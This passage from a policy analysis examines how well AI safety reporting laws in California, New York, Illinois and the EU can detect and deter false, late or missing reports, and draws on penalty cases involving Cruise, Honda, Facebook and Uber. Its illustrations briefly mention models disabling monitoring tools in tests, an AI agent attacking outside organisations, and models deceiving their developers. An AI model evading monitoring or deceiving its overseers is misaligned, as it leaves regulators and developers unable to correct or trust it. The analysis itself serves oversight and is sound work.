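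California dropped a similar duty from SB 53 before passing it. In 2026 it enacted two laws on auditing, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. The first, SB 813, takes effect in January 2027. It sets up a voluntary framework, under the state's Government Operations Agency, for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*), so a developer with something to hide can decline an assessment.

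The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, only auditors on a state registry may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with California law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) says that reasonable payment from the audited company is not in itself a conflict of interest. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. They may take such a job after the audit, although an earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months.

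AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access to information, and their report goes to the client, not the state. The report must disclose material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. If a developer published the report to reassure customers, a reader might learn that the auditor never received the raw test logs. The auditor must also keep the supporting documents for ten years, so the attorney general could seek evidence from the auditor as well as the developer.

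There may not be enough auditors to do this work. Business groups opposing AB 1405 called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards and resources. They had an interest in delaying the bill, but their concern is serious for Illinois, where developers must find competent auditors in little more than a year.

### Subpoenas

An attorney general can demand a company's records without evidence of a breach. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that an investigative subpoena is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is reasonably definite and the information is relevant. California could therefore make spot checks, such as demanding the logs behind one risk summary from each large developer every year. In September 2026, the California Attorney General announced that his office was monitoring the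 AI industry's compliance with state law more broadly, but its known subpoena to OpenAI followed a public incident.

Other authorities can demand documents. The Office of the Alabama Attorney General ordered OpenAI to produce records under the state's law on deceptive trade practices (*Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, 2026), and the US Federal Trade Commission was reportedly expanding an inquiry into AI developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Each new inquiry makes a lie harder to sustain, because the company has to give every authority the same false account.

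The authorities can't always compare those accounts. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the federal government and other suitable state agencies. That provision does not mention the summaries of internal-use assessments, which only staff with a specific need may see. A developer that sends California a false summary therefore runs less risk of another government noticing a contradiction.

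If a company gives an incomplete answer to a subpoena, the attorney general has to go to court for a fuller one, and the judge may narrow the demand. This can take months, which matters if California has only a year to sue. In the OpenAI dispute, the attorney general sued about seven weeks after announcing the subpoena. The European Commission can test a model itself, so an incomplete answer is less of an obstacle.

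A subpoena also can't recover records that no longer exist. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers redacted public documents, not test logs in general. A company that routinely deletes logs after 90 days may have nothing left to produce. Deleting them after an investigation begins is far riskier, because knowingly destroying evidence is a crime.

### Victims and watchdogs

When a model harms someone outside the company, the victim may discover the incident before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's complaint. A developer can hardly rely on keeping such an incident secret. But the victim may be unable to trace the attack to a particular company's model, and may prefer not to tell its customers about the intrusion.

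Members of the public can report critical safety incidents directly to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. A hospital that reports an attack by an unknown AI agent therefore has no guarantee that anyone will compare its report with developers' reports.

Watchdogs can compare published documents with published promises, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's missing risk tiers. This method costs little and is good at catching omissions, but it is much worse at catching false numbers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures. If one company reports a 2% failure rate and another reports 9%, an outsider can't tell whether the first has a safer model, used an easier test or lied.

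Outside researchers can also estimate how much computing power went into a model. Suppose their estimate is 3 × 10^25 operations and could be wrong by a factor of three either way. The true figure would be between 10^25 and 9 × 10^25, so the developer probably owed the European Commission a notice. An estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 with the same error would not show that a notice was due, because the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^24. Researchers may not know that a model exists if the company has never released it.

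### Which breaches are easiest to detect?

The table ranks breaches from the easiest to the hardest to detect. The ranking is a judgement based on who holds the evidence, since nobody has measured the chances of detection.

| Rank | Breach | Who could notice | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No published safety framework | Anyone | Almost certain |
| 2 | No transparency report for a released model | Anyone who knows of the release | Almost certain |
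| 3 | No disclosure statement in New York or Illinois | The state agency; in Illinois also the public, from the agency's list of developers that have filed | Very high for a well-known developer |
| 4 | Transparency report omits a result that the framework promised | Watchdogs and rival companies | High |
| 5 | No report of an incident that harmed outsiders | Victims and security researchers | Fairly high if they can identify the model |
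| 6 | No EU notice for a model above the compute threshold | The Commission and outside researchers | High for a released model far above the threshold; low for a secret or borderline one |
| 7 | No summary of internal-use assessments | The state agency, though it may not know whether there was anything to summarise | Moderate, since the agency can ask |
| 8 | No report of an incident inside the company | Employees, and perhaps an auditor | Low |
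| 9 | False internal-use summary or understated risk assessment | A few employees, and perhaps an auditor | Lowest |

An understated assessment is harder to detect than a hidden internal incident because it may depend on one person's judgement. Dozens of people know that something happened if a model disables a monitoring tool and work stops for a day. But when a tester decides that 14 failures came from a faulty test, only a few people have seen those failures, and they may sincerely disagree about whether the report is false.

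Late reports can also be hard to detect. The Office of Emergency Services knows when a report arrived, but the 15 days start when the company discovers the incident. SB 53 requires the reporting form to include the date of the incident, not the date of discovery. If a company discovers an injury on March 1 and reports it on March 20, the report will look on time if the company says it learned of the injury on March 8. Internal messages could expose the lie, but the state would need a reason to request them.

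The failures that are easiest to detect tend to be the ones governments least need to know about. A missing web page does little harm because everyone can see it is missing. The false summary can leave officials believing that an unreleased model is safe, and no outsider can correct them.

### Staff and money

Checking whether documents have arrived takes few people. If California has eight large developers and each sends four internal-use summaries a year, one official could log all 32. But verifying their contents requires specialists who can read test logs, and perhaps access to the models and enough computing power to repeat the tests.

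California has begun to recruit such expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment report cited earlier as Ziosi, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general's complaint against OpenAI lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta. They may have other cases, but one lawsuit over a public incident occupies a sizeable team, which limits how many less visible breaches the office can pursue.

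Regulating auditors also costs money. The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). That equals five to ten maximum penalties under SB 53, and it would pay for enrolling auditors and handling complaints about them, not for checking developers' reports.

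Large developers will pay for the AI offices in New York and Illinois, so those budgets can grow without directly taking tax money from schools or hospitals, but the states still have to find qualified staff. When the European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 employees. Many of them work on research, industrial policy and other parts of the AI Act, so far fewer can investigate a frontier developer.

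### Can anyone estimate the probability?

The p in the deterrence formula has two parts:

p = d × s

Here d is the chance that the authorities discover the misreporting before the deadline for a penalty, and s is the chance that they then impose one. Suppose the chance of discovering a false summary is 10% in each year. If the state has n years to act, then

d = 1 − 0.9^n

This gives 10% for California if its deadline is one year, 19% for Illinois (two years), 27% for New York (three years) and 41% for the EU (five years). If the authorities succeed in half the cases they discover, p is 5% in California and about 20% in the EU. California's disadvantage would largely disappear if its courts decided that the year starts only when the state learns of the falsehood.

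The 10% figure is invented. To replace it with a real one, researchers would need to know how many notifications were false or missing, including those that nobody caught. They can't get this from a count of penalties, because two penalties in a year could mean that regulators caught both offenders or two out of 50.

Random checks would be the most reliable source of evidence on how often false reports are found out. Officials could pick summaries at random, obtain the underlying logs and see how many summaries were false. They could then compare that rate with the number of false summaries that tips and complaints had exposed. With so few developers, the results would be imprecise for years. If officials checked 30 summaries and found no false ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

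Another method compares two independent sources. If whistleblowers reveal A breaches, auditors find B, and M breaches appear on both lists, the total number is roughly

N ≈ A × B / M

With 6 breaches from whistleblowers, 10 from auditors and 3 on both lists, the estimated total is 20. The two sources together found 13 of them, or 65%. That percentage would be too high if both sources tended to find the same obvious breaches and miss the same well-hidden ones. The method gives no estimate if no breach is on both lists.

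None of the regimes has produced evidence of either kind. Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents, and the state's attorney general must publish one on tips from covered employees. Both will contain only anonymised totals of the reports that officials reviewed. Illinois will publish its first report on incidents in 2029, and its first compulsory audits are more than a year away. The European Commission has not yet announced that it has found any frontier developer to have misreported. A low number of incidents in California's first report could reflect safe models, a narrow definition of an incident, or companies failing to report incidents.

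## What have penalties for misreporting achieved in other industries?

Regulators in other industries punish large firms for misreporting itself, but the fines have usually been well under 1% of the firm's annual revenue. The punished firms generally corrected their reports. There is less evidence that the penalties made other firms report more honestly.

### A crash report that left out the dragging

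Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within a day and send an update on the tenth day. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise describes the crash that led to the penalty. On October 2, 2023, another driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet.

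The reporting form asks for a written account of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day reports and did not add it until November 3.

NHTSA could have discovered the omission by watching the full video that Cruise sent it the day after the crash. Cruise employees had tried to show the video on a call that morning, but the part with the dragging failed to play, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Sending the video did not excuse leaving the dragging out of the written report, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted a criminal charge of providing a false record to influence the investigation.

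Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine, the ordinary federal maximum for an organisation on one felony count. Prosecutors charged no individual and agreed not to pursue the charge against Cruise if it met its obligations for three years. They gave the company credit for investigating itself, making witnesses available and ensuring that the employees responsible no longer worked there.

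Each day without a complete report counted as a separate violation, with a maximum penalty of roughly $27,000. The first report was incomplete for 31 days and the second for 23, so the maximum for the two was about $1.5 million. Cruise paid NHTSA close to that amount, although the order contains no explanation of the figure.

The crash cost Cruise far more than these fines. General Motors reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million, and California's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500 (SFist, 2024). California's motor vehicle department took away Cruise's driverless licence, and the company suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars (Fortune, 2024). The department said the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented their safety, so only part of this loss was a punishment for misreporting.

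Under the consent order, Cruise also had to report on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations every 90 days for two years. It reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four of them. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, less than three months after the order, which left little time to see whether the closer supervision worked.

### Eleven years of missing injury reports

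Carmakers must send NHTSA quarterly reports on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, which the agency uses to look for defects. Honda failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury between 2003 and 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2015).

NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Honda gives mundane causes for the gaps in Honda's reports. Employees did not enter some dates in a database, and coding errors kept other incidents out of the reports. Honda also interpreted "notice received by a manufacturer" too narrowly and excluded some documents from third parties. The failures may have begun innocently, but according to the journalist Angelo Young, Honda admitted that it had known of the problem since 2011 and did not comply until late 2014.

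Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Fines Honda $70M for Lapses in Reporting* (2015) reported that an outside audit, ordered by regulators in September 2014, revealed the full extent of Honda's underreporting. Eight of the missing cases involved ruptured air bags made by Takata (Nawaguna, 2015). The defect was already the subject of huge recalls, and complete reports would have given NHTSA more evidence about it.

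Honda paid $35 million for failing to report 1,729 death and injury claims, and another $35 million for failing to report warranty claims and similar records. Each sum was the legal maximum for a series of violations. Each violation could be fined up to $7,000 a day, so a company reached the cap after a total of 5,000 days of violations. Three unreported death or injury claims, each about four and a half years late, would have reached it, so the other 1,726 did not increase the maximum fine.

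Penalties reflect the length of a delay much better when no cap limits them. The Department of Transportation's list of penalties for 2014 includes $441,000 from General Motors for failing to fully answer a compulsory set of questions by the deadline. That equals $7,000 a day for 63 days.

Honda had to submit the missing reports, write new procedures, train its staff every year, pay for two outside audits and publish the audit results. NHTSA closed the case in April 2016 because Honda had completed these tasks, but it explicitly made no finding on how well Honda had done them (*ODI Resume*, 2016).

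The Honda case did not quickly lead every other carmaker to comply. In December 2015, Fiat Chrysler agreed to pay $70 million for the same kind of failure, also dating back to 2003. NHTSA had pointed out a discrepancy in the company's data that July, more than six months after Honda's penalty became public. That same December, Congress tripled the penalty cap to $105 million.

### Misleading answers about WhatsApp

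The closest precedent for the AI Act is the European Commission's own enforcement of EU merger rules. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of turnover for intentionally or negligently giving incorrect or misleading information.

When Facebook asked for permission to buy WhatsApp in 2014, it said that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. It said so in the notification form and again in reply to a request for information. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to Facebook accounts. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), automatic matching was already possible in 2014 and Facebook employees knew it.

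The Commission treated the form and the reply as separate infringements and fined Facebook €110 million. It did not need to show that the false claim had changed its decision. It had also assessed the merger on the assumption that matching was possible and still found no competition problem, so it left its approval in place and Facebook kept WhatsApp. Agence Europe reported that the European consumer organisation BEUC regretted that the approval stood.

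The European Commission fined Facebook about half of what a fine of 1% of turnover would have been, according to Agence Europe. The Commission reduced the amount because Facebook admitted the infringement and gave up its rights to a hearing and to see the file. An AI developer that makes a similar admission can probably expect a similar reduction.

After fining Facebook in May 2017, the Commission fined General Electric €52 million and the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million for incorrect information in merger cases. Both companies had supplied the information before the Facebook fine, so their cases are poor evidence that it failed to deter others. They don't show that it succeeded either, because nobody knows how many false merger filings went unnoticed afterwards.

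### Late and incomplete breach notices

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required companies to notify a regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The maximum fine for breaking this duty is 2% of turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher. Actual fines have been much smaller. For example, the Dutch regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 for notifying it 22 days late.

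In September 2018, Meta, then called Facebook, reported a breach that affected about 29 million accounts. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) found that the notice left out information that Meta could and should have included. It fined the company €8 million for the incomplete notice, €3 million for failing to document the breach properly, and €240 million for flaws in the design of Facebook's systems.

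All these violations carried the same maximum fine, yet the two reporting failures accounted for less than a twentieth of the total fine. Meta had disclosed the breach, which makes this a milder case than concealment. The Irish regulator took more than six years to impose the fine.

Uber learned in November 2016 that hackers had copied data on 57 million people, but it did not tell the Dutch regulator until November 21, 2017, according to NL Times' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €600,000 over data leak* (2018). Dutch law at the time required notice within 72 hours. The regulator fined Uber €600,000, or about €1,600 for each day of delay. Even so, it was the regulator's first significant fine for a privacy violation (CMS's *Dutch Authority fines Uber for violation data breach regulation* (2018)).

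American states were much more severe. Uber agreed to pay $148 million to all 50 states and the District of Columbia, and to improve its data security. Fortune (2018) quotes an official who called it "one of the most egregious cases we've ever seen in terms of notification". The settlement covered about 600,000 drivers nationwide whose licence numbers the hackers had taken. The states had a large group of identifiable victims, which a regulator will often lack when a developer hides a failed safety test.

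### The security chief who hid a breach

Uber's breach also led to a rare criminal conviction of an executive, chief security officer Joseph Sullivan. He was already helping Uber respond to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation of an earlier breach. Ten days after he testified to the FTC under oath, he learned that hackers had broken in again in a similar way.

According to *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Uber covered up the breach by paying the hackers $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement that presented the theft as security research. Sullivan helped draft the agreement. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber encrypted its stored data, although the breach had shown that some of it was unencrypted.

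The breach was still secret when Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in the autumn of 2017. Sullivan told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. The FTC then withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with Uber and prepared a new one that added reporting duties.

A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing the hackers' felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, according to KTVU's *Former Uber exec sentenced for covering up data breach* (2023). The judge instead imposed three years' probation and a $50,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*). The judge also warned that the next defendant in such a case should expect prison.

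Sullivan was probably the first security executive to face criminal charges over the handling of a data breach, and the case divided the profession (Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023)). The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in June 2026 (MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026)). Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which admitted that its staff had failed to report the breach and agreed to cooperate. They also did not charge its former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, whom Sullivan had told about the hackers' agreement.

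An AI safety manager who persuades a company to hide an incident from a federal investigation could be guilty on the same basis as Sullivan. He argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether that would be a defence, because the jury must also have found that he caused Uber, which did have a duty, to stay silent.

But the obstruction law requires a pending federal proceeding or an inquiry by Congress, so hiding an incident from California's Office of Emergency Services would not normally qualify. The other offence requires someone to have committed a federal felony, as Uber's hackers had. An AI model cannot commit a felony because it is not a legal person, so a manager who hid a break-in by a model would not be concealing a felony unless a human had committed one.

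Managers caught misreporting lose their jobs more often than they are prosecuted. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation*, tracked 2,206 people whom US authorities had held responsible for false financial reports. By the end of the enforcement process, 93% had lost their jobs and 28% had faced criminal charges and penalties. The figures cover only people the authorities identified, so a manager considering a lie faces a lower risk of either outcome.

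### What fines of this size would mean for an AI developer

The table expresses each penalty as a share of the company's revenue the year before, and applies that share to the developer from the earlier example, which earned $40 billion a year and gained $15 million by omitting a test result. The last column shows how likely a penalty would have to be to cancel that gain, ignoring lawsuits and lost customers.

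| Penalty | Amount | Share of yearly revenue | Same share of $40 billion | Chance needed to cancel a $15 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, two federal penalties | $2 million | 0.001% of General Motors' revenue | $0.5 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| Uber, Netherlands | €600,000 | 0.009% | $3.4 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| Meta, reporting failures only | €11 million | 0.009% | $3.4 million | Even certainty is not enough |
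| Honda | $70 million | 0.06% | $24 million | About 60% |
| Facebook | €110 million | 0.44% | $176 million | About 9% |
| Uber, US states | $148 million | 1.9% | $750 million | 2% |

At a 20% chance of a penalty, only the last two would deter the developer. The settlement with the states also punished Uber for weak security, so a late report alone would cost less.

For the EU, it may be better to compare each fine with its legal maximum. Facebook's fine was about 44% of its maximum, which was 1% of turnover, while Meta's fines for misreporting were about 0.4% of its maximum, which was 2% of turnover. The AI Act's maximum for the developer in the example is $1.2 billion, so the same fractions would give fines of about $530 million and $5 million. The smaller fine would not cancel the gain even if the developer were certain to pay it. The Facebook case is probably the better guide because it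 involved the same regulator and a similar offence, but one case is weak evidence for a prediction.

### Do inspections and fines change what firms report?

Individual cases cannot show whether a penalty improved reporting, because nobody knows what the company would have reported without it. Studies of many workplaces come closer to showing whether penalties have this effect.

Laplante and Rilstone (1996), in *Environmental Inspections and Emissions of the Pulp and Paper Industry in Quebec*, studied mills that reported their own water pollution to the government. They compared each mill's reports with its past inspections and the estimated likelihood of another. Inspections and the threat of them reduced reported pollution by about 28%. Inspections also made the mills report more often, which is direct evidence that checking a firm can reduce missing reports.

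Fining one firm can also improve compliance at others. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, examined how American pulp and paper mills behaved after regulators fined a mill in the same state. One additional fine reduced the state's violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of this reduction came from the regulator's tougher reputation among all mills, rather than from an extra effect on the fined mill. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

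Both studies used pollution figures that the mills reported themselves. A mill can avoid a fine by polluting less or by underreporting its pollution, and the two look the same in the data. Fewer reported violations after a fine are therefore weak evidence that reports have become more honest.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) avoided this problem in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. California's workplace safety agency had randomly chosen some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. The researchers compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen, and counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of employers' own logs. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Employers' logs might have shown an increase, because an inspection can make a company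 record injuries that it used to leave out. The study did not measure whether inspections made employers report more honestly.

*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. Facilities were more likely to report violations if the authorities had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had been promised immunity from prosecution.

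Even so, many incidents can go unreported when the law requires reporting but the penalty is modest. Since January 2015, American employers under federal supervision have had to report every work-related amputation or hospital admission to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration within 24 hours. The agency received 10,388 reports of severe injuries in the first year. After comparing these reports with injury claims in several states, it estimated that employers might have failed to report half or more of such injuries.

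### How far the comparison holds for AI

Carmakers, polluters and AI developers all hold most of the evidence their regulators need. Outside checks exposed reporting failures at Honda, a later product announcement exposed them at Facebook, and new management exposed them at Uber. Similar events could expose a false AI report. For example, a developer may say its model can't perform some dangerous task, then contradict itself, as Facebook did, when it sells a later version that can.

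A major difference is that frontier AI has perhaps eight large developers. A regulator overseeing hundreds of paper mills can spot one that reports unusually little pollution, and researchers can compare mills in states that imposed fines with mills in states that did not. Neither method works well with so few firms. The small number could strengthen deterrence, however, because every developer's lawyers would read the first penalty decision closely. Developers still might not act on it, as Fiat Chrysler was slow to respond to the Honda case.

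AI companies also change faster than these regulators acted. The Irish regulator took six years to punish Meta's incomplete notice. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in one year. Six years after a false AI report, the developer might have retired the model, and the managers who signed the report might have left. A company that would gain immediately from misreporting has good reason to discount a fine that is years away.

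Measurement is the hardest difference to overcome. Amputations are easy to count, and laboratories have standard tests for water pollution. But a model's ability to deceive its developer has no agreed unit, and two competent teams can test the same model and get different results. Even Honda, which had to count deaths and injuries, misread what qualified as "notice" of one. California's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" is far vaguer, so a regulator would find it much harder to prove a developer's reading wrong.

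## Would heavier penalties improve reporting, and what else might?

Heavier fines would make deliberate lies less profitable, but on their own they could lead companies to investigate themselves less, write vaguer reports and send agencies trivial notices. A high maximum fine would probably work better with a large, guaranteed discount for companies that report their own violations. The main reform proposals of 2026 mostly address what developers must report and who checks it, not the penalties for misreporting.

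### How a heavier fine can backfire

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that corporate fines can backfire by discouraging companies from investigating themselves. An internal review deters employees from misreporting, but it also produces written findings and witnesses, which make the authorities more likely to learn of any violation that still occurs.

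Suppose a developer with no internal review sends four false reports a year, and the state penalises 5% of them. A review would cut the number of false reports to two but raise the share penalised to 30%, so the expected number of penalties would rise from 0.2 to 0.6 a year. This would add $400,000 a year to the developer's expected fines if each fine were $1 million, and $4 million if each were $10 million. The heavier fine would therefore give the developer a stronger reason not to introduce a review.

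California's wording adds to the problem, because the 15 days for reporting an incident start only when the company discovers it. If a company never reads its logs, those 15 days may never start.

Some precautions don't have this drawback. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, distinguish measures that prevent misconduct from measures that uncover it. Software that copies every test result straight into the report makes it harder for an employee to leave one out, without exposing old violations. Heavier fines encourage a company to install such software but may discourage it from going through last year's logs.

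Arlen and Kraakman propose a high penalty, reduced for companies that monitor, investigate and report. The reduction has to be large. With a $10 million fine, a company whose review has found a false report faces a 30% chance of paying in full if it stays silent, so it will come forward if the reduced fine is below $3 million. But a company without a review expects to pay only $2 million a year in total. It will start a review, and report the two violations it finds, only if the reduced fine is below $1 million each. A reduction large enough to persuade a company to report a known violation may therefore be too small to persuade it to start a review. Arlen and Kraakman concluded that the US sentencing guidelines, which already offered reductions, did not give companies the right incentives to police themselves.

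Heavy fines for false statements also encourage vague ones. If a model disabled a monitoring tool in 14 of 200 trials and a wrong number could cost $100 million, the company's lawyers may prefer to write that the model "sometimes behaved in ways that merit further study". The state could hardly prove that sentence false, and would learn almost nothing from it. Similarly, heavier penalties for breaking promises in safety frameworks will lead companies to make fewer firm promises.

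Agencies can reduce this problem by specifying what a report must contain. If the form requires the number of trials and failures, and any changes the testers made afterwards, a vague answer makes the report incomplete. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith also protects a company that checks its figures carefully and still gets one wrong. However, a form can't stop a company from choosing an easy test.

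The risk of trivial notices comes from punishing missing reports but not unnecessary ones. A company that cares only about money will report a doubtful event if

q × p × F > c

Suppose filing a report costs a company $5,000, and staying silent about a reportable event carries a 10% chance of a penalty. A $1 million fine then makes the company report any event that is more than 5% likely to be legally reportable. A $50 million fine lowers that threshold to 0.1%, so the company will report almost anything.

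In September 2018, after the EU's much larger fines for data breaches took effect that May, the deputy commissioner of Britain's data protection regulator, James Dipple-Johnstone, said its breach line was receiving about 500 calls a week. About a third of the callers decided, after talking to staff, that they did not need to report their breach.

Frontier AI has perhaps eight large developers, so there should be fewer unnecessary notices. If each developer sent 50 a year, a few officials could sort all 400. The number could be much higher if the law covered every monitoring alert, since a company may run thousands of AI agents at once. In that case, a clear definition of a reportable incident would help more than a low fine, because a low fine also weakens the incentive to report serious events.

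### Why a discount can bring in more reports

A company that has sent a false report or missed a deadline gains by coming forward only if the fine for doing so is below the expected penalty for silence. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that a discount large enough to meet this condition also saves the state money on investigations.

Suppose developers send a state 30 summaries of safety tests, five of them false. The fine for a false summary is $10 million. Officials check a random 20% of the summaries at a cost of $50,000 each, and a check always reveals whether a summary is false. They spend $300,000 on six checks and, on average, find one false summary. A company that lied in one summary would pay $2 million on average.

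The state now offers to settle for $1.9 million with any company that corrects its summary before officials ask about it. All five companies are better off accepting. Officials learn of five false summaries instead of one, and checking 20% of the other 25 costs only $250,000. The expected cost of lying falls only from $2 million to $1.9 million, so the offer hardly weakens deterrence.

This reasoning also supports a higher maximum fine. At a 10% chance of a penalty, the state could charge up to $5 million and still get the report under a $50 million cap, compared with $100,000 under SB 53's cap.

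The law should state the discount in advance, since a company that has to rely on a prosecutor's goodwill may stay silent. The discount should end when officials first ask about the matter. SB 53's July 2025 draft let companies correct a harmless first violation after the state notified them, which gave them little reason to come forward earlier.

Kaplow and Shavell's model leaves out what investors, customers and other governments do after a confession. Duball reported that California subpoenaed OpenAI as the company was revealing more incidents. Suppose a confession would cost a company $10 million in lawsuits and lost sales, and exposure by someone else would cost $15 million plus a $10 million fine. With a 20% chance of exposure, silence would cost an expected $5 million, so the company would stay silent even if the state waived the whole fine for confessing.

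Confidentiality may therefore matter more than the size of the penalty discount. SB 53 already keeps incident reports out of public records. But California can't promise leniency on behalf of New York or the European Commission, so a developer that confesses to one authority must consider what the others will do if they find out.

### Other sanctions lawmakers could use

The table shows which kinds of misreporting each alternative would address.

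| Sanction | False reports | Late reports | Missing reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap based on turnover | Yes | Only if the delay is serious | Yes, if someone discovers the omission |
| Fine that grows daily | Until the company corrects them | Yes | Yes, if the agency knows a report is due |
| Surrender of gains | Yes, if the lie earned money that a court can trace | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Certification by a named executive | Yes | Partly | Yes, if the executive certifies that nothing is missing |
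| Suspension of a model's release | Once someone discovers them | Yes, for documents due before release | Yes, for documents due before release |

A cap based on turnover would mainly help deter lies that protect a valuable release. The developer in the earlier example earned $40 billion a year and gained $15 million by omitting a test result. If the chance of a penalty is 5%, the fine must be at least $300 million, or 0.75% of turnover, to cancel that gain. A state cap of 1% would be high enough, so states would not need to copy the EU's 3%. But they would need a fixed minimum for the cap, as in the EU, to reach developers with large investments and little revenue.

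The constitutional ban on excessive fines would limit such penalties but probably not rule them out. In *People v. R.J. Reynolds* (2005), the California Supreme Court said the factors courts should weigh include a company's culpability, the harm and the company's ability to pay. A deliberate lie about a model that can design pathogens might justify a $300 million fine, but a harmless form filed a day late could not.

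A daily fine works best when the agency already knows a document is due, as with the disclosure statements in New York and Illinois. States could extend daily fines to safety frameworks and transparency reports.

For hidden incidents, a daily fine can discourage a company from ever coming forward. Suppose the fine is D per day, the company has already been silent for t days, and there is a probability p that the authorities will discover the incident on day T. Reporting now costs t × D, while silence costs an expected p × T × D. The company reports only if

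t < p × T

With p at 10% and T at 400 days, the company has a financial reason to report only during the first 40 days. If D is $100,000, reporting on day 100 costs $10 million, while staying silent has an expected cost of $4 million. Lawmakers could avoid this by capping the total penalty for companies that report unprompted and charging the full amount to those that don't.

Making a company surrender its gains from a lie is too weak a penalty on its own, because the company may never have to pay. If it has a 20% chance of having to return $15 million, it still expects to keep $12 million. At those odds, a court would have to take five times the gain to make the lie unprofitable. The gain is also hard to calculate, but American securities law offers a useful model. Under *SEC v. First City Financial* (1989), the government only has to give a reasonable estimate of the profits linked to the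 violation, and the defendant must then show that the estimate is wrong. A similar rule for AI would put that burden on the company, which has the sales records. Surrender of gains would do little about a late incident report that earned the company nothing.

Certification makes an executive personally responsible for a report. Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, notes that managers are obvious targets for incentives because they have power over employees, but that civil liability and private pay arrangements have limited effects on them. Since 2002, American law has required chief executives of public companies to certify their financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that does not meet the law's requirements can face 10 years in prison, or 20 if the violation is wilful.

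If an executive certifies only that a summary is accurate, the company can still hide an incident by sending nothing. If the executive instead certifies each quarter that the company has reported every incident the law covers, hiding one makes the certificate false. New York already makes it a crime to file a written statement with a public office knowing that it is false, so a certificate there would mainly help prosecutors prove who knew what. Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion* describes Arlen as strongly in favour of keeping corporate criminal liability and in favour of prosecuting responsible officers.

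An executive can still sign a notification without knowing whether it is accurate. The law could require the executive to make a reasonable inquiry first and get a signature from the head of each testing team. This would not help if one tester deleted the failed results before anyone else saw them. Executives who fear prison may also have their lawyers make the wording as vague as possible.

The simplest remedy for a missing transparency report would be for the state to bar the company from selling the model until it publishes the report. In the $40 billion example, the delay would cost the company about $2.2 million in profit a day, more than twice California's maximum penalty. The company could end the delay by publishing the report, so the state would not have to prove intent or calculate a fine.

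Suspension is harder to justify when the false report concerns a model already on the market, because hospitals and other customers may depend on that model. They would need time to switch, and the company should have a prompt hearing before a judge. Suspension has little effect on a model the company uses only internally, unless the state can restrict internal use too.

### What reformers asked for in 2026

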